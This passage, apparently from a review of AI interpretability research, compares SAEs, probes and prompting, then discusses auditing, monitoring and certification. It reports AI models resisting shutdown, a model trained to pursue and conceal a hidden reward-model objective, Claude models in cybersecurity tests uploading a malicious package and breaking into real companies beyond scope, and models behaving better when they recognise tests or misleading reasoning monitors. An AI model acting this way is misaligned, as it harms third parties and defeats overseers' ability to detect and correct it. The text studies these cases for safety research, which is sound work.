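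SAEs can't show an advantage on a task where the simple method is almost perfect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 classification tasks, some of them much harder, such as guessing whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once choosing from five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. Choosing by test score would have favored the larger group of methods, because its best score will usually be higher by luck alone.

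With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. SAE probes also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when the researchers deliberately made some labels wrong.

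On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" after researchers changed the language of the test sentences. An AI model ranked the probe's eight features by relevance, placing a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024, so irrelevant features explained some of the failure.

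### Steering compared with prompting

SAE features might still be useful for controlling a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

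score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concepts in text. The table shows averages over the models and layers tested:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
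|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

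Prompting was the best way to steer the model, and SAE features did poorly. The detection results are harder to interpret because a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the best methods. The linear probe results also show that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but almost useless for making the model produce it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels may explain part of the SAEs' poor results. The automatic labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, so a feature could fail the test because its label was wrong. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't help steering.

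In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) reported a partial rebuttal. They labelled features using tags, such as "baseball", that people had added to Stack Exchange posts. They looked for features active on many tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens elsewhere, discarded those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With a steering strength tuned for each match, these features came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench but trailed prompting.

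This shows that some SAE features steer far better than the 2025 results suggested. However, AxBench started from a list of concepts and tested the SAE on each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a promising feature. The SAE may have no good feature for the particular behaviour someone needs to control.

Newer SAE designs have not clearly beaten simpler methods either. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which train small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own and are less prone to absorption. But many of the improvements since 2023 have been in reconstruction, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

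Prompting has an advantage in these comparisons because developers train models to follow instructions. Steering may be more useful when the problem is how a model interprets the prompt. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

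The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The direction might also have contained something that directly encouraged bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

### Finding a hidden objective

Classifying prompts and steering towards a chosen concept both require someone to know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, by contrast, some researchers plant a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They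 then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where those scores were wrong.

Four teams looked for the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Since this team lacked both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

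Some evidence suggests that the data mattered most. Google DeepMind points out that the training set included obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" (a search by topic rather than exact words). Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents play the game. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. An SAE trained on those documents can have a feature for reward-model bias, and the texts that activate this feature lead the agent to the study.

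Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made the game harder for their NLAs. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general data that excluded the invented documents. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, its report had to establish that the model had learned about its biases as a documented flaw in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

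According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

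NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but made no difference when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study. Those agents searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once. They did better than the agents with all of the data, which mostly searched the later stages of training because they expected the cause to be there.

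This is the best result here for an interpretability tool, but an auditor in a real case would lack some of its advantages:

- The researchers applied the NLA just before the middle of the model, at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two thirds of the way through did not mention reward models, although it often named particular biases.
- The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained traces of the invented study. A description could therefore draw on what the NLA already knew as well as on the activation.
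- An auditor doesn't know which reports are right. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to pick it out from the failures.

The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them see what the behaviours had in common.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

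Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer, but planting a flaw can make it easier to find. The invented study gave the model a name for its objective and an explanation of it, which is ideal for a tool that describes activations in words. A flaw that arises by accident may have no name and may come from many small influences in training. Anthropic notes that there may be no specific data responsible for it. Google DeepMind thinks models with planted flaws are useful for testing methods, but warns that they are so artificial that researchers could end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

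Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective, but many accidental flaws are not concealed. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Researchers at Google DeepMind read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown did, the model always complied.

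This explanation needed no access to the model's internals, and changing the prompt tested it directly. It may not apply to every model, because Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Success in an auditing game therefore shows that a method can find one kind of flaw, but we can't convert a 12–15% success rate into the chance of finding a flaw that arose naturally.

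### The case for pragmatic interpretability

These results have contributed to a dispute about what interpretability researchers should work on. After its experiments with harmful prompts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. By December 2025, it had also given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim.

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations better with fewer active features, but afterwards it could not say what a given improvement was good for. It learned more from tests on practical tasks. It therefore recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. The team says researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit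 and then test what they have found by making a prediction.

The team also thinks complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, because dictionaries still leave large errors and backup components make causal experiments hard to interpret. Modern systems take many steps and use tools, so there is much more to explain than a single output. Partial understanding has already been useful, as with the steering of Sonnet 4.5. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, methods that help soon are more valuable.

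The team still wants some researchers to continue ambitious work, but thinks they should judge it by the same standard, which is whether it produces results on real tasks.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements. Each one reveals a little, and the overall picture can mislead. Ambitious interpretability would be more like using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. It would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model could be either well-meaning or pretending to be.

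Another argument for deeper understanding is that future AI systems may be very different from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on a new system, but if they know only that it passed a benchmark, they may get no warning before it fails. A reader of the post adds that developers who rely on a simple signal, such as a probe for deception, may end up training models to evade it. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead.

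Gao also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much performance falls. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. The circuit published in 2022 for "Mary and John" sentences had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In newer weight-sparse models, circuits for behaviours of similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, though these models are specially trained to be readable.

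The history of science gives some support to this view. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Interpretability has smaller examples. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, says that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Such examples don't show how often open-ended research pays off, because people rarely remember the projects that led nowhere. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements.

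*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, adds that practical tests can select the wrong research. Interpretability tools have overhead that black-box methods avoid, yet they have to beat those methods by the standards used for black-box methods. The tests therefore favor work that improves a score, which may not be the work that explains the most.

### Does failure today count against the long-term aim?

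The negative results are strong evidence that current SAEs do not cleanly separate the concepts people care about. A linear probe found a direction for harmful intent that worked on new datasets and new jailbreaks, while a small set of SAE features did not. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. This could explain that one failure, but it is a less convincing explanation for the results on 113 different tasks.

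These results are weaker evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovery. A method trained on labelled examples of what people want to detect should be hard to beat, but SAEs are meant to reveal things nobody thought to label, such as the question marks in the harmless prompts. SAEs still need to be compared with simple methods for this purpose, and they did not help in the automated auditing game.

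The results provide even less evidence about full reverse-engineering, which doesn't depend on SAEs. Its most valuable use might also come late in the work. To show that a model has no hidden objective, researchers would have to rule one out everywhere in the model, and they can't do that with an explanation of only 60% of its computation. Full reverse-engineering could therefore progress for years without outperforming a linear probe on any task.

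The same defence could be made for a project that was never going to succeed. One commenter on Gao's post argues that no person could fully understand an AI system, because these systems absorb so much of the world's detail. Even understanding a single answer, the commenter argues, requires checking that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for partial understanding. Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports the point about detail, but it doesn't rule out an explanation that people consult one part at a time.

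Supporters of the ambitious approach therefore need milestones they could miss before the final goal is in reach. Gao suggests one, a fully interpretable model with the ability of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Researchers could test their explanation of such a model by using it to predict what the model does on new inputs and after changes to its internals. If they still could not make these predictions after years of well-funded work on so small a model, that would be much stronger evidence against the long-term aim than an interpretability tool performing worse than a linear probe.

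## How far can interpretability justify trust in a deployed system?

A tool can be good at finding flaws in a model without being good enough to show that the model has none. How much trust it can justify therefore depends on what people use it for:

| Use | What the tool has to do | What happens if it misses something |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | Suggest explanations for behaviour that people already know about | Investigators still have the transcript and can try other methods |
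| Flagging suspicious cases | Pick out cases for a closer look | Nobody looks at the missed case |
| Supporting a release decision | Find most serious flaws before the public uses the model | A flawed model goes into use, with other safeguards around it |
| Certifying that a model is safe | Find every serious flaw, on any input the model might get | People rely on a flawed model because of the certificate |

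### What a clean result shows

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and checks it with a tool that raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If p is the prior probability of a flaw, d the share of flawed models the tool detects, and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

probability of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

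Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. The tool passes 855 of the sound ones. If it catches 60% of the flawed ones, it passes the other 20, so 20 of the 875 models with a clean result are flawed, or about 2.3%. If it catches only 20%, it passes 40 flawed models, and the risk after a clean result is 40/895, or about 4.5%, barely below the 5% risk before the test.

An alarm is more informative than a clean result. The 60% tool flags 30 flawed models and 95 sound ones, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is flawed from 5% to 24%. Most alarms are still false, but investigators can follow them up with other methods, whereas a clean result gives them nothing to follow up.

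Nobody knows the detection rate for natural flaws, because measuring it would require a collection of naturally flawed models whose flaws are all known. Auditing games with planted flaws give only a rough estimate. A developer who thinks detection rates of 60% and 20% are equally likely should estimate the risk after a clean result at about 3.4%.

Using several tools helps if they miss different flaws. Two independent tools that each catch 60% of flaws would lower the risk to about 1.0% if both gave clean results. If both missed the same flaws and raised the same false alarms, the second clean result would leave the risk at 2.3%.

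Repeated attempts can also weaken a test. Suppose a developer retrains a model after each alarm and checks it again, for up to three checks in total, without removing the flaw. If a flawed model has an independent 40% chance of passing each check, it has a 78% chance of passing one of them. A model that passes then has about a 4.0% chance of being flawed.

### Investigating incidents

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked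 a credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Throughout the incidents, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this largely at face value and described them as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements.

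The investigators looked for beliefs the model had not written down by reading NLA descriptions of its activations. They also used the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, T-lens signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, the NLA descriptions suggested that it was real.

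These numbers are consistent with the model having had unwritten doubts, but they are weak evidence for it. The T-lens difference is small, and a word like "perhaps" could reflect uncertainty about something else. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate in a test where the environment really was simulated. If the NLA also described 15% of the actions in that test as real, most of the 19% would be tool error. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

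The NLA also described some of the model's answers to later questions as rationalisations. Anthropic counted this signal as stable if at least three of five NLA runs each marked ten or more tokens this way. Of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated, 103 (4%) had a stable signal. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise an answer that does argue for continuing.

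A comparison on another model partly addresses this. An internal research model, involved in a separate incident, often said that it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. This counts in favour of the tool, but at a rate of about 5%, a small comparison group could easily show no signals by chance. A group of 15 answers would show none about half the time.

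Changing the evidence and running the models again gave clearer results. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it described the target as possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

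The same approach identified a different cause when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. The model already represented the company as real, and its behaviour depended on whether it represented the attack as permitted.

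Interpretability added a little to these investigations, mainly by supporting suspicions that other evidence had already raised. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly. Rerunning edited transcripts doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original situation.

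A similar incident occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In this case AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model. They found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They also found similar problems in other companies' models. This evidence of misalignment did not depend on knowing what the model privately believed. The researchers recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour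 seriously even if a model writes that it is in a simulation.

### Monitoring models in use

Investigators start from a known event, but a monitor has to find such events among a huge number of ordinary ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 10 of a million transcripts are harmful, a monitor that catches 60% of them and flags 0.1% of the rest produces 6 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Such a monitor can still be useful if a second, more careful check follows.

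To search for further break-ins, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and a detection rate measured only on the included transcripts would not account for that kind of omission.

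Most monitors examine what a model writes and does. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's arguments led the monitor, too, to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead this way. However, other defences did not depend on detecting what the model believed. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three attacks.

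This problem is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't express in writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research into how models think and generalise.

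Lindsey gives several reasons. Recent incidents have made people want to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted. More of that thinking may also be happening without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and translating activations into text has proved easier.

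Such translation tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A weak monitor can still help as a second line. If a monitor that reads outputs catches 90% of harmful cases, and one that reads activations catches 30% of the rest, together they catch 93%. The second monitor adds nothing if it catches only cases that the first already catches, so developers need to measure how much the two overlap.

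The change resembles the one that Google DeepMind announced a year earlier. Two of the leading interpretability teams have now stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as their main aim. This shows that neither team expects it to soon produce what safety work needs, but not that it is impossible.

The volume of activations is also a practical problem. An SAE with 100 active features per token produces 100,000 feature activations for a 1,000-token reply, and many of them describe grammar or single words. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before applying an SAE, which would leave about 100 features to read. In tests on a small open model, a judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using averaged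 features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones. Averaged features would be quicker to read when monitoring a model, but they might miss a harmful detail that takes up only a few tokens.

UK AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A detection rate measured on today's models may therefore be higher than the rate the same technique would achieve on later models.

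### Checks before release

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in situations that might tempt it to do harm. If the model recognises these tests and behaves better as a result, the developers will miss flaws. Suppose the tests catch 60% of flawed models that don't recognise them and none that do. If half of flawed models recognise the tests, the detection rate falls to 30%. In the earlier example, a clean result would then lower the risk only from 5% to 3.9%.

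One concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that it might behave better when it knew it was being tested. Its misalignment rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cited this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as one of the case studies that influenced his team's change of direction.

The experiment supported a release decision in a way behavioural tests alone could not, because it estimated how much the model's awareness of being tested improved its results. The 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in normal use, since the test scenarios are unusually tempting. Nor is it an upper limit, because the model may have other ways of representing a test that the steering left intact. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's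 researchers concluded that the awareness was not malicious. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but awareness of being tested can make results misleading even without malice.

Anthropic continued to use evidence from model internals when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. It compared contrasting prompts to find relevant groups of SAE features, but says that studying transcripts with these features is still unwieldy. The publication Transformer reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed even more awareness of being tested than Opus 4.6.

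The cybersecurity incidents show how much such assessments can miss. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

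Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence of this kind to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. This claim supports several others, because finding no sign of severe misalignment is reassuring only if such misalignment would probably leave a sign that Anthropic could find. In terms of Bayes' rule, Anthropic is claiming that its overall detection rate is high. The report acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

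In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

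Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' reason for agreeing still matters. If a model seems safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and evidence about alignment has to replace it. Current interpretability tools can contribute to that evidence, but nothing in these assessments suggests that they could provide most of it.

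### Could interpretability certify a model as safe?

Testing alone can't certify a widely used model. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a million conversations would therefore take about three million tests without a failure, all resembling real use. At that rate, a model with 100 million conversations a day could still fail 100 times a day. Testers also can't reproduce every situation in which a capable model might behave differently.

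Explaining a model's internals could in principle justify more trust than testing its behavior, because proof that the model has no mechanism for deceiving people would also cover untested inputs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this kind of understanding is essential before AI systems become extremely powerful. He compares the long-term aim to a medical scan that would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, and let developers check whether a fix had worked. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems through interpretability by 2027.

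Amodei makes a good case that such a scan would be valuable, but this doesn't show that anyone can build it in time. Even a scan that met his standard would not certify that a system is safe. With the 5% prior and 10% false-alarm rate, a tool that detected 90% of flaws would leave about a 0.6% chance of a flaw after a clean result. That might be low enough to release a chatbot with other safeguards, but it would be a high risk for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

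Nanda is more modest in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are likely to provide highly reliable evidence that a very capable system is safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, and showing that deception is absent is much harder than finding an example of it. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. This fits the evidence from 2026 well, including the limited role of internal evidence in the incident investigations. However, several imperfect layers can share a weakness, so developers may still have no reliable way to rule out deception.

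Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work on saliency maps, feature visualisation and SAEs have produced little of practical value, and that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which people can't understand by tracing each small part. They would put more effort into top-down methods for monitoring and controlling models. These methods look for patterns across a model's whole internal state that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

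One reply is that this objection applies mainly to complete reverse-engineering. The methods Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer also read and change activations, and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 used such methods. Top-down methods also need validation, since a direction that seems to represent honesty may instead represent something that usually accompanies it. The comparison with weather is also imperfect. Forecasters can trust a model they only partly understand because they compare its forecasts with the actual weather every day. Developers have no such record for hidden deception, because successful deception leaves no obvious failure to count.

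Their criticism is stronger as an argument about certification. Proving that a model contains no harmful mechanism would require a nearly complete explanation of the model, which may have to be extremely long if the model operates in a complex environment. The proof would also have to hold when prompts are reworded, and rewording can substantially change the explanations that current tools produce. No existing tool comes close to meeting these conditions for a large model.

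### The danger of false confidence

A weak tool can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause a disaster, and human reviewers would prevent half of those disasters, leaving a risk of 2.5%. The developer then runs a tool that catches 20% of such flaws, gets a clean result and dismisses the reviewers. The chance of a flaw falls to about 4%, but without reviewers that is also the chance of a disaster, up from 2.5%. The tool's evidence was correct but weak, and the risk rose because the developer dismissed the reviewers in response to it.

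Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Explanations in fluent English may increase this risk because they are easier to believe than a list of numbers. Anthropic's first account of its cybersecurity incidents shows that false confidence can arise without interpretability tools. The model's written reasoning contained a clear story about a simulation, which its developer initially accepted.

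Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust from reliance in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They define trust as confidence based on understanding, familiarity or a system's apparent competence, and reliance as practical dependence on a system that performs consistently and whose outputs people can check. They want experts to certify AI systems by testing the systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would reserve technical interpretability for studying models. They cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems for explaining AI, which found that most gave users shallow explanations that did little to help them understand the AI.

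Their proposal suits a system that reads X-rays, because doctors can compare its conclusions with later diagnoses. It is less suitable for the flaws that worry Amodei, which might appear only in rare situations or when a model's inputs suggest that nobody is checking. Evidence from inside the model could reveal some of the flaws that outcome tests miss, provided that other safeguards stay in place even when this evidence shows no problem.

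### What the law requires

Laws on explaining AI decisions require something much narrower than an account of a model's mechanisms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Afroogh and colleagues say this made explanation a compliance matter for companies.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the duty in a case about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

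The EU's AI Act adds further duties, which take effect at different times:

- **General-purpose models.** Since 2 August 2025, developers of models like GPT and Claude have had to document how they built and tested them. Those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.
- **Chatbots.** Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
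- **High-risk systems.** Providers must make systems for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.
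- **Individual decisions.** Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The article formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Developers can meet many of these duties without looking inside a model. They can document how they trained it, what it is for, how accurate it is and where it fails. The duty to evaluate the most powerful models doesn't require explaining their mechanisms either, so a company could comply using behavioural tests alone.

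Explaining an individual decision is harder. Suppose a bank uses a language model to help assess loan applications, and the model writes that it rejected one because the applicant's income was too low. That explanation is clear but may be false, since models often leave out what influenced them. Feature attribution is also risky, because common methods can give an input the same score whether raising it would help or hurt the applicant.

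The bank could instead run the same application many times with different incomes. If the model recommends approval in 10% of runs at the applicant's real income and in 85% at a slightly higher one, income was probably a main element of the decision. The bank should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's name and the wording of the application, because they may affect the result too. These tests would provide the kind of information the court suggested, but they wouldn't show how the model used the income. They could also miss an influence that nobody thought to vary, though internal tools might suggest what else to test.
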